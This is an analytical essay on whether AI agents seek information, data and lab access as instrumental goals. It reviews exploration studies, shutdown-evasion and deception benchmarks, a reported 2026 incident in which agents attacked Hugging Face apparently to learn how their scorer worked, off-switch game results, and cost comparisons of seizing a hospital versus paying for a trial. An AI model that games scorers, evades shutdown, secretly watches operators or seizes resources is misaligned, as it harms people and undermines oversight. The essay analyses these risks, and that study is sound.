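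*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, tested language models on such games without further training. Robust exploration was rare, according to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which also reviews later research. According to this review, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that most models did worse than people at open-ended exploration, partly because they decided too early. Zhang and colleagues found the same year that models that reason before answering explored more like people in simple games, but still struggled in more complex ones.

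*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settled on a poor lever early unless they were instructed to explore. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models explored too little both when two levers each paid out 25% of the time and when one paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Making the models' choices more random changed their surface behaviour but not their underlying strategy. The game with equal payouts is weak evidence of a harmful mistake, since a model that never switched levers would lose nothing. But there was still a reason to check both levers, because their payouts were unknown at the start.

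### Inability, incentive and misplaced confidence

A model might explore too little because it cannot explore well, because its training gave it no reason to, or because it wrongly believes it already knows the answer.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) directly measured models' ability to gather information. They put models in three simulated environments: a household, a crafting game with hidden recipes, and ScienceWorld, where an agent has to discover and apply scientific rules. They gave the models no task except to gather as much useful information as they could in up to 100 steps. For each environment, they listed the facts a competent explorer should find, such as locations and usable objects, and calculated the share each model found. They then gave each model's notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether the notes helped it complete tasks.

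| Explorer | Facts found, average | Facts found in ScienceWorld | Change in the small model's success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 32.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | 15.4% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 29.3% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | 12.9% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 33.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 38.7% | +2.0 |
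| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | 89.3% | +8.6 |

The small models explored poorly even when told to explore, and their notes did slightly more harm than good. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, found most of what was there. Lack of ability is therefore a plausible explanation for failing to explore in small models but not in strong ones. These figures don't show whether Claude would have explored if the instructions had only given it a task.

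Reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing tasks made the small models worse explorers. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate from 24.9% to 68.4% but nearly halved the share of facts the model found. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which a task reward taught agents to gather information. The difference is probably due to how much stayed the same during training. Denil and colleagues chose new masses for every puzzle, so agents had to push the blocks each time to learn about them. If an environment's layout and commands stay much the same from one task to the next, an agent can learn them once and stop exploring. Ye and colleagues similarly point out that task training usually takes place in known or unchanging conditions. When they altered the household by moving objects, changing what actions required and adding distractions, the model trained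 only on tasks performed substantially worse.

Ye and colleagues also trained small models to explore, mixing one exploration attempt with every five task attempts and rewarding exploration by the share of facts found. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9% after task training alone and 77.2% after the mixed training. With the mixed training, it reached 79.5% when it could explore before starting the task. The exploration reward is a kind of curiosity bonus, so this training did not reward only the task, but the results suggest that lack of incentive had been part of the problem.

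Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, came closest to repeating the original test with language models. In one of their tasks, a model could answer a factual question from memory or look up some relevant text first. A right answer after a lookup earned a fixed fraction of the full reward. Suppose this fraction is 0.8 and the model is right 75% of the time after a lookup. It then earns 60% of the full reward on average, so it should look up the text if its chance of being right from memory is below 60%.

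To make this choice well, the model needs an accurate estimate of how reliable its memory is. Ding and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence on questions about obscure facts, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. A simple correction reduced the gap to 3 points. In the example above, a model with 30% accuracy but 90% confidence would answer from memory and earn half of what it could have.

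In another task, a model had to write code to read a data file without being told the file's format. It could give up some reward to test one feature of the format, or run its code to see whether it worked. Models fell short of the best strategy in both tasks, even after reinforcement learning on the discounted task reward. They did better when Ding and colleagues gave them estimates of the relevant probabilities. In a simpler game, finding a prize in one of several boxes, the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B could follow the best strategy when given the probabilities. Much of the failure therefore came from poor estimates of uncertainty, since the models could reason from good ones.

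Labels can also make a model falsely confident. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the levers in a bandit game labels that suggested their payoffs. The models explored less and relied more on the labels. Their results improved when the labels matched the payoffs and got much worse when the labels didn't. A model that trusts a label has little reason to test it, so exploring less might be sensible given the model's beliefs, but the model doesn't check whether those beliefs are true.

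Not every question or lookup is a sign that the agent values information. Ding and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches. This fixed routine may be useful, but it doesn't depend on how much the answers would help. One would have to vary the user's request or penalize questions to find out whether the system asks because the answers would help.

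### Tests of instrumental goals

*InstrumentalEval*, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether language models express instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. No category is about seeking information or access. Hacking is the closest, because a break-in can provide data, but it covers hacking for any purpose.

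The tasks are written scenarios. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It is asked how it would handle this, including any steps that people might not notice. Another language model then judges whether the response shows the behaviour in question. The scenario already gives the model access to the attendee database, so it never has to decide whether to seek that access. It also can't spend resources to make an observation, or find out later whether one would have helped.

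Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this benchmark to test publicly released versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, saved at different stages of its training. After training on example answers, 19 of its 76 responses (25.0%) counted as instrumental. Training on preferences between answers raised this rate to 38.2%. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the rate peaked at 46.1% and then dropped to 11.8% in the final version. A larger model from the same family dropped from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end.

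The drop between the first stage and the last is statistically significant, though there were only 76 tasks. The peak is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that point, compared with 88% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues also cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. Models often write longer chains of reasoning as this kind of training goes on, so some later responses may have been cut off before the model described its plan, which could lower the rate for reasons unrelated to its goals.

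Alparslan and colleagues suggest that being rewarded for correct maths and code gives the model little direct incentive to acquire resources or deceive anyone, though they don't claim that it has become safe. It also has little direct incentive to gather information, since solving maths problems is limited by computation rather than by information. The study therefore provides some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models express more instrumental goals, but no evidence about whether they would seek sensors, data or laboratories.

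### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining in was to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

If this was the real reason, the incident shows that agents can seek information as a means outside an experiment designed to encourage it. Facts about a scoring system are of little use except for getting a better score. One case can refute the claim that AI agents never do this, but it can't show how often they do.

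Another possible explanation is that earlier training rewarded agents for investigating how their work was scored, and they continued out of habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The joint inquiry covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it did not answer that question. An agent's stated reasons may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

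Even if no habit was involved, the agents were all trying to do well in an evaluation. Learning about the scorer is an obvious step for an agent that was rewarded in training for high scores, but agents with other goals might have no interest in it. The agents also worked together, so the hundreds that gave the same reason are not independent cases. Nobody could compare them with similar agents for whom the information was useless or harder to get.

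### Choosing between thinking and looking

The designs support different conclusions about information as a means:

| Study | Price of an observation | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Denil and colleagues | A smaller reward after each step | A task reward can teach an agent to look more when a question is harder |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | None | A task reward can teach an agent to choose useful interventions |
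| DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team | Time in each attempt | One agent can learn to experiment for many goals |
| Ye and colleagues | None while exploring | Training on tasks can weaken exploration |
| Ding and colleagues | A smaller reward after each lookup or test | Models can weigh the price better if they know the probabilities |
| Alparslan and colleagues | No observations for sale | Nothing about seeking information |

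None of these experiments let an agent choose between more compute and more observations. Denil and colleagues' agent did the same amount of calculation at every step. Ding and colleagues reduced a model's reward when it looked something up or ran a test, but the reward didn't depend on how long the model thought. Shen and colleagues compared longer thinking with more action on websites, but they decided how much of each the agent would do.

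The safes from the start suggest a more direct test. An agent could face some safes with a code calculated from π, some with a random code on a card inside, and some with a π code that is also on a card. It would earn a reward for each safe it opened and lose some reward whenever it reasoned or looked. An agent that understood the difference between the codes would reason about the first kind of safe and look at the card for the second, whatever the deductions, as long as the reward for opening the safe exceeded them. For the third kind, it would choose the option with the smaller deduction. An agent that reasoned or looked out of habit would use much the same mix of the two for every kind of safe. Repeating the test with agents that wanted different things from the safes would show whether the preference depended on their goals.

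## What a need for access changes in arguments about resource acquisition

Arguments that capable agents will acquire resources usually concern matter, energy and computers. Bostrom, who treats information as part of cognitive enhancement, gives several reasons why an agent might not want information, besides the resources needed to get it. Much information is irrelevant to the agent's goals, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Some agents might value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, or because knowing them would make a commitment less believable.

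He argues separately that agents would seek resources, and sees far fewer limits on how much they would want. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, and self-replicating space probes would make both very easy to collect. Even an agent that cared about only one planet could use matter from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to work out the best way to run the planet.

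One of Bostrom's examples of unlimited resource acquisition is also an example of information gathering. An agent has the single goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, then keep acquiring resources to check again. Each check would help much less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. It would use the resources to make observations because it can't work out by reasoning alone whether, for example, a paperclip has fallen behind the machine.

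Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded. Each check finds a mistake nine times in ten, never gives a false alarm, and lets the agent fix whatever it finds. The first check raises the probability of success to 0.999 and the second to 0.9999, so they are worth 0.009 and 0.0009. All checks together can't be worth more than 0.01, which is the value of perfect information here. If each check lowers the payoff by 0.001, the agent should make one and stop. A wish for certainty leads to unlimited acquisition only if the agent loses nothing by acquiring things, which is a condition Bostrom specifies.

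The calculation also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the mistake. If the agent's camera always miscounts in the same way, a thousand more photographs won't help, but weighing the paperclips might. An agent that wants to be certain therefore has a reason to want several kinds of sensor, as well as more of the same kind.

### Information as a wider set of options

Tarsney gives a more precise account of why agents might want power, and it also covers information. Each plan open to an agent leads to a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries the agent can choose from, and treats having more power as having a larger set.

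Suppose three closed boxes contain an apple, a pear and a plum, in random order, and an agent can take one box. Whichever it takes, it has a 1/3 chance of each fruit, so all three choices give it the same lottery. Now suppose it can look inside one box before choosing. If it wants the apple, it can take that box if the apple is inside and otherwise take one of the other two. Its chance of getting the apple is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If it only wants to avoid the plum, it can always do so by taking the box it looked in unless the plum is inside.

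Tarsney compares situations in several ways, two of which matter most here:

- **Inclusion.** The better situation offers every lottery that the other one does, and at least one more.
- **Interiority.** The better situation extends the other one's lotteries in every direction. Starting from any of them, the agent can move a little probability from any outcome to any other.

Looking inside a box meets both conditions, but a sensor that reports only whether a box contains the apple meets just the first. It lets the agent raise or lower its chance of getting the apple, but leaves the pear and the plum equally likely. An agent that likes pears best and plums least, with apples exactly halfway between, would gain nothing from this sensor.

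He then asks what an agent would choose if nobody knew its final goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that it isn't indifferent to everything. He concludes that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a situation that is better by inclusion (Proposition 1). If a tenth of agents gained nothing from the apple sensor and chose at random, 95% of all agents would take it. He also concludes that the agent is practically certain to choose a situation that is better by interiority (Proposition 2).

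Free information never removes a lottery from an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This step proves Good's theorem, and it means the two propositions apply to information. Tarsney adds that agents may take risks to improve their situation. Suppose looking inside a box risks leaving the agent with no fruit, which is as bad as getting the worst fruit. An agent that only wants the apple should accept a risk of up to 1/2, while one that only wants to avoid the plum should accept up to 1/3.

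The propositions don't predict whether an agent will seek sensors or processors, because Tarsney counts new evidence and better processing of old evidence as the same kind of improvement. Both expand the set of lotteries. If the agent already had an encrypted photograph of the open boxes, decrypting it would be as good as looking inside them. But his definitions do give an answer once the problem is specified. Without the photograph, looking inside a box adds lotteries and a faster processor doesn't. So in an information-limited problem, an agent that wants more power in this sense should want access.

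A more serious limitation is that real options can seldom be ranked in either way. An agent that spends its money on a telescope gives up whatever it could have done with a new computer. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two offers, which for three fruits are:

| Offer | Value if the agent only wants to avoid the plum | Value if it only wants the apple |
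|---|---|---|
| Rule out one fruit and get either of the others at random | 1 | 1/2 |
| Get a chosen fruit with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please should take the first offer, and one that is hard to please should take the second. The mining company and the speculator disagreed over the two surveys for a similar reason. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which almost any agent would want. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like today's, where many others have power too. Most laboratories and databases already have owners, so an agent that needs access will often be in the latter situation, at least at first.

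### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Like Thorstad, Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If a superintelligent agent only wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, collecting resources first would just delay the delivery.

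Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But he finds that she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that allow her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she will choose afterwards.

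The fruit example suggests that a bias towards free information can still exist under similar assumptions. There are six possible results, because Sia can get any of the three fruits with or without having looked. Suppose her desire for each result comes from the same bell curve, so she may also like or dislike looking for its own sake. About 72% of such agents would look inside one box, and about 81% would look inside all three if they could. Sia gets the average of three desires if she doesn't look, but looking lets her make the best fruit more likely or avoid the worst.

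Costs can remove this bias. If looking inside one box cost every agent half of the bell curve's standard deviation, only about half of them would do it. Gallow points out that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so people who reply that costs will be low for a superintelligence like Sia are assuming something about her desires.

The result about complete plans is also weaker than it might seem, because the convergence thesis is mainly about early steps, and many different plans can begin with the same step. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once she takes one. If there are 100 prizes, each equally likely to be her favorite, there is a 99% chance that she will wait, since she takes the first only if she likes it best. Building a laboratory could be a similar first step if a large share of the best plans needed one.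 But a laboratory also uses up resources that other plans need, so whether building one is a likely first step depends on the case.

Another problem is that Sia's random desires are unlike those of any real agent. She can't infer from how much she likes one possible world how much she likes another, even if they differ by only one grain of sand. Most recognisable goals, such as curing a disease, are about features that many worlds share. The goals of real AI systems will also depend on how people train them. Tarsney similarly says he hasn't shown that future agents' goals will be anything like random.

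Other researchers disagree about how strong the general thesis is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proved that in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent running and its options open. Thorstad argues that theorems like this don't show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, and they consider it an open question exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

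Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This matters especially for information. If the mining company's survey finds no ore, the company becomes less hopeful of a profit, even though the survey was worth having. Information promotes the company's goal only in the sense that the company could expect to do better with it than without it.

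### When experiments are the scarce input

Two thought experiments show how the argument for acquiring resources changes with the kind of problem. In the first, which Turner attributes to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an agent that has to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers to maximise its chance of success. In the second, which Thorstad quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, it reads all the medical literature and comes up with millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks, it gives every living person several tumours to test the compounds.

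Minsky's agent is limited by computation, so it wants people's matter and energy. Russell's agent has plenty of ideas but needs to find out which of them work, so it wants to experiment on people's bodies. If each test took 1,000 people, the Earth's eight billion people would be enough to test about eight million compounds at once. Both agents take everything they can reach, but Russell's has a reason to keep people alive.

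Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would treat such an instruction so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that an advanced system would understand what people wanted, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since, as Turner points out, an AI could know people would disapprove of a plan and carry it out anyway.

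A shortage of experiments doesn't necessarily reduce an agent's interest in ordinary resources, because laboratories need buildings, materials, energy and staff. The water company needed money for measurements as well as for compute. An agent that can't make progress by thinking may therefore want even more money than one that can, but spend it on different things.

An agent that needs access may also want things that are hard to buy. A hospital won't usually let a stranger run a trial just because the stranger has money. Qualifications, a good reputation and official approval could be worth more to such an agent than another data centre. Someone who monitored only the agent's chips and electricity would miss some signs that it was acquiring resources.

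Another difference is that the value of information about any one decision has a limit. Perfect information about the ore is worth 30 to the mining company. Once the company knows whether there is ore, further surveys are worthless for that decision. By contrast, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel.

But the limit rises with the stakes. If the mine and its possible gains and losses were a thousand times larger, perfect information would be worth 30,000. Perfect information could be worth up to the same total if the company had a thousand separate sites to consider. An agent that keeps acquiring resources will face more and larger decisions about how to use them, so its demand for information can keep growing too. The limit restrains only agents that have few decisions to make, and only if making observations takes resources.

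Agents with purely mathematical goals also need information. Calculating digits of π is limited by computation and requires no observations, but an agent that wants to calculate as many as possible still has to find out where to get energy, which of its computers are failing, and whether anyone plans to switch it off.

### Compute, data and laboratory access compared

An agent that needs to know something might look for compute, data or a laboratory, and these differ as resources.

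| | Compute | Data | Laboratory access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can several agents use the same unit? | Only in turn | Yes, by copying it | Only in turn, unless they want the same experiment |
| Can an agent save it for later? | No, an idle hour is lost | Yes, though it may go out of date | No, an idle hour is lost |
| What it can't provide | Observations nobody has made | Answers to questions nobody has measured | Quick analysis of the results |
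| What an agent needs to get it | Chips and energy | Permission, or one successful copy | Equipment, materials, time and often people |

In some fields, such as AI research, experiments run on computers, and the first and last columns overlap.

Because agents can copy data, they have less reason to fight over it. Suppose ten agents each need the same 100 measurements, at $100 per measurement. If each pays for its own set, they spend $100,000, but if they share one set, they spend $10,000. They can share even if they want the results for different purposes. More generally, Tarsney notes that power isn't always competitive. In a group of people who would accept any pizza topping that someone suggested, each person has complete power over the order.

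This kind of sharing doesn't work if the data are valuable only while secret. A trader who learns about a bad harvest before anyone else can profit from it, but not once the whole market knows. Such an agent has a reason both to get the information and to keep others from getting it.

Data can be copied, so it is also easier to steal than access to a laboratory. An agent that breaks into a database needs to succeed only once, and the owner may not notice because nothing is missing. To steal instrument time, the agent has to control the instrument throughout the experiment. A telescope can point in only one direction at a time, so the astronomers who had booked it would soon find out.

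An agent cannot always replace laboratory access with a large collection of stolen data. If it needs to know whether one gene affects another and nobody has done the right experiment, the data it needs does not exist, so it has to run the experiment itself or persuade someone else to.

### Buying access or taking it

An agent that needs a laboratory can pay for its services or try to take control of it. Suppose a trial's result is worth 10 to the agent, and a hospital would run the trial for 4. Buying the trial gives the agent a net benefit of 6. If the agent seizes the hospital instead, it pays nothing, but each year there is a 10% chance that somebody will take the hospital back and end the trial.

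For a three-year trial, the agent has a 73% chance of keeping control to the end, so seizing the hospital is worth 7.3, more than buying the trial. For a five-year trial, the chance drops to 59%, and buying the trial is slightly better. Slow experiments therefore give an agent a reason to cooperate, because it needs a long period without interference from other people.

Force can also lower the quality of the results. Doctors and patients held against their will may keep poor records, lie about symptoms or sabotage the trial. If this reduced the value of the result from 10 to 8, seizing the hospital for three years would be worth only 5.8, and the agent should buy the trial after all. Force works better when the agent can easily check what it gets. A locksmith under threat might give a false code for a safe, but the agent would find out as soon as it tried the code. It can't check a patient's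 account of her pain this way.

These reasons to cooperate weaken as the agent becomes more capable. If the annual chance of losing the hospital were only 2%, seizing it for the five-year trial would be worth 9. Robots that could do the staff's work would remove another reason. The model also leaves out any concern the agent has for people for their own sake, which might rule out force however much the agent stood to gain.

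An agent that could do everything else itself would still need human subjects to learn some things about people, such as whether a medicine relieves their pain. But it could need them as subjects without needing their consent. Russell's cancer system, for example, needs living patients but doesn't ask for their permission.

### The off-switch game

People are also a source of information about what they want, so an agent whose goal is to serve someone has a stronger reason to let that person stay in control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

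Suppose the robot is considering digging up a woman's lawn to plant vegetables. It believes there is a 0.4 probability that she would value this at 100 and a 0.6 probability that she would value it at −50. These are the mining company's figures, so digging at once is worth 10 and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she allows the digging only if she wants it, her decision has the same effect as a perfect survey. Waiting is therefore worth 40, which is 30 more than digging at once.

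For an action with unknown utility U to a rational human, the general formula is:

incentive to wait = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term, 40 here, is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the second, 30, is what it gains over acting at once. Neither can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch. It has a positive reason to leave the switch alone as long as it is unsure whether she wants the action.

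Her choice has to depend on what she wants. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether or not the digging was a good idea, the robot would learn nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a less extreme example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it already knows it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

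### When the agent has learned enough

The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot is 99% sure that the woman wants the vegetables, waiting is worth only 0.5 more than digging, and if it is completely sure, waiting is worth no more than digging. If she makes the wrong decision 2% of the time, whatever she wants, the robot should bypass her once it is more than about 96% sure that she wants the digging, because it expects her mistakes to do more harm than its own.

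A common objection is that a robot that values people as a source of information has a reason to learn as much as it can about what they want, perhaps by watching them. Once it has learned everything they can tell it, it no longer needs them for information, and so loses that reason to let them switch it off.

If the robot has learned correctly, this may do little harm, since it will do what the woman wants anyway. Certainty is much more dangerous if the robot is wrong. A robot that hadn't considered that the woman might care about the worms in her lawn could become sure that she wanted it to dig, just as the agent became certain that a genuine coin was fake. If she then tried to switch it off, the robot would dismiss this as a mistake, even though it was the best evidence that its model of her was incomplete.

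How soon the reason fades also depends on the robot's work. A robot that looks after the same lawn every year might soon have little left to ask, while one that makes new kinds of decisions for people whose wishes keep changing could have good questions for much longer.

Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the human and the robot different information. They find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it may know something the human doesn't, such as that an alarming step is harmless. More information or communication never lowers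 the joint payoff they can expect, but the designer still has to weigh that payoff against keeping the robot willing to defer.

These results are all about robots that want to help. An agent that only wants paperclips doesn't care whether the woman approves. It might still value what she knows about steel prices, which would give it a reason to keep asking her questions but no reason to let her keep control of the off switch.

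### Surveillance

Agents that need information about people can harm them without taking anything. If an agent copies someone's messages, that person keeps the messages but loses her privacy. She may also avoid certain subjects if she suspects that her messages are being read. Arguments about resource acquisition tend to leave out this harm because they are mainly about what an agent takes away or uses up.

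Many goals could give an agent a reason to watch people. A company might want to predict what they will buy, and a government might want to predict how they will vote. An agent trying to avoid being switched off might want to know what its operators are planning. Where recording takes few resources, the agent doesn't need to know in advance which details will be useful, so it has a reason to keep almost everything.

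An agent may also have a reason to watch people in secret. People often behave differently when they know they are being watched, and they may refuse to deal with an agent that knows too much. A farmer, for example, might refuse to deal with a neighbour after finding out that the neighbour had seen the flood forecast. Asking for consent can therefore make information less valuable as well as delay it.

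A robot that is trying to be helpful has some of the same incentives. It is willing to wait for the woman's decision because it is uncertain what she would say, and the same uncertainty gives it a reason to read her messages and film her in the garden to find out. Its designers could restrict it to asking her questions, but she would then have to answer many of them, and the robot would probably make more mistakes about things she had never thought to mention.

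## Where access to the physical world limits progress

An agent that gains access to a laboratory still has to wait for its experiments to finish. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent in the laboratory and 60 spent reading, planning and analysing results. If an AI system does the reading, planning and analysis ten times as fast, those 60 days become 6. The project then takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the laboratory work would still take 40 days, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

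In general, if laboratory work takes up a fraction f of the time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

speedup = 1 / [f + (1 − f)/s]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel.

In the 46-day version of the project, laboratory work takes up 87% of the time. Making the thinking ten times faster again would save 5.4 days, while doubling the speed of the laboratory work would save 20 days. An agent in this position should next put its effort into speeding up the laboratory work.

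The calculation treats the amount of laboratory work as fixed, but better thinking can reduce it. An agent that chose its experiments well enough to need only a third of them would finish in about 19 days, 5.2 times as fast as at the start. In some cases, as with AlphaFold, a prediction removes the need for an experiment. Thinking can also add to the laboratory's work if it produces plausible ideas faster than anyone can test them.

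### More ideas than tests

Some scientists say this is already happening. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study published by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in September 2026, included a survey of 637 scientists. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

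These scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. About 77% used AI intensively or frequently in their research, and 7% used it rarely or never. Heavy users are probably also the most likely to have more ideas than they can test, so the figures may be too high for scientists in general. The figures are also based on the scientists' impressions. A backlog can grow because a laboratory has lost staff as well as because its scientists have more ideas.

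Checking AI output also takes time. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's lead authors, told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

An industry survey shows a similar gap between desk work and lab work. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders. 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. If each leader named only one area, as the figures suggest, the 1% means that almost nobody thought AI was most useful in the wet lab, though it may still be useful there.

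Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains the change by separating three jobs: having ideas, finding the best candidate solution, and testing whether an idea is right, called validation. AI agents have made the first two much faster, but validation remains slow in most fields. For example, the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first was the answer his team had found.

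Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Penadés could recognise the right explanation only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team with only the list would still have had to test which of the five explanations, if any, was true.

A better list of candidates can still save laboratory time. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist is generally better at choosing, and even this small comparison required laboratory tests of all five.

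Google DeepMind has a vested interest in this diagnosis because it builds such agents and asks governments to fund the laboratories that would make them more useful. But its account agrees with the survey and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also calls experimental validation expensive and time-consuming.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians can often check an idea using only a computer. They can write a proof in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a program to check every step. An AI system can therefore propose a proof, learn that it fails, and try again without waiting for anything in the physical world. Finding a proof this way is computation-limited, like the π safe problem.

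Results from 2026 show how quickly such a field can move. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, as reported in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026). Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but those without one may contain errors.

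DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also looked at a problem about networks. The task is to build the largest network in which each point has no more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. Mathematicians keep a public table of the records for 126 versions of this problem. They added 192 new records between the start of 2026 and 7 October, covering 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben warns that the history of older records is incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the increase.

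Human review is a slow step in mathematics. Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than mathematicians can review them. In February 2026, mathematicians tested such systems with ten unpublished research problems, and Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. At that rate, a single system could keep several reviewers busy. But an agent that only needed to establish whether a theorem was true could rely on a Lean proof without waiting for anyone to understand it.

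### What automated laboratories do now

If laboratory work is the slowest step in research, one remedy is to let AI systems run the laboratory. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that agents need to control real instruments because a scientist may notice an unexpected clue during an experiment and change course at once.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a *cloud laboratory*, an automated laboratory that customers control through software, to make a protein more cheaply without using living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results for the next round.

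Over six rounds and six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set that record, called the result "a pretty big deal", according to Scientific American.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices. The largest jump came in the fourth round, just after the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and improved the DNA and cell extract used in every mixture. They didn't compare GPT-5 with a simpler method of choosing the mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the result covers one protein and one production system.

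People also did much of the work. They wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and changed some solutions that the machines couldn't dispense accurately.

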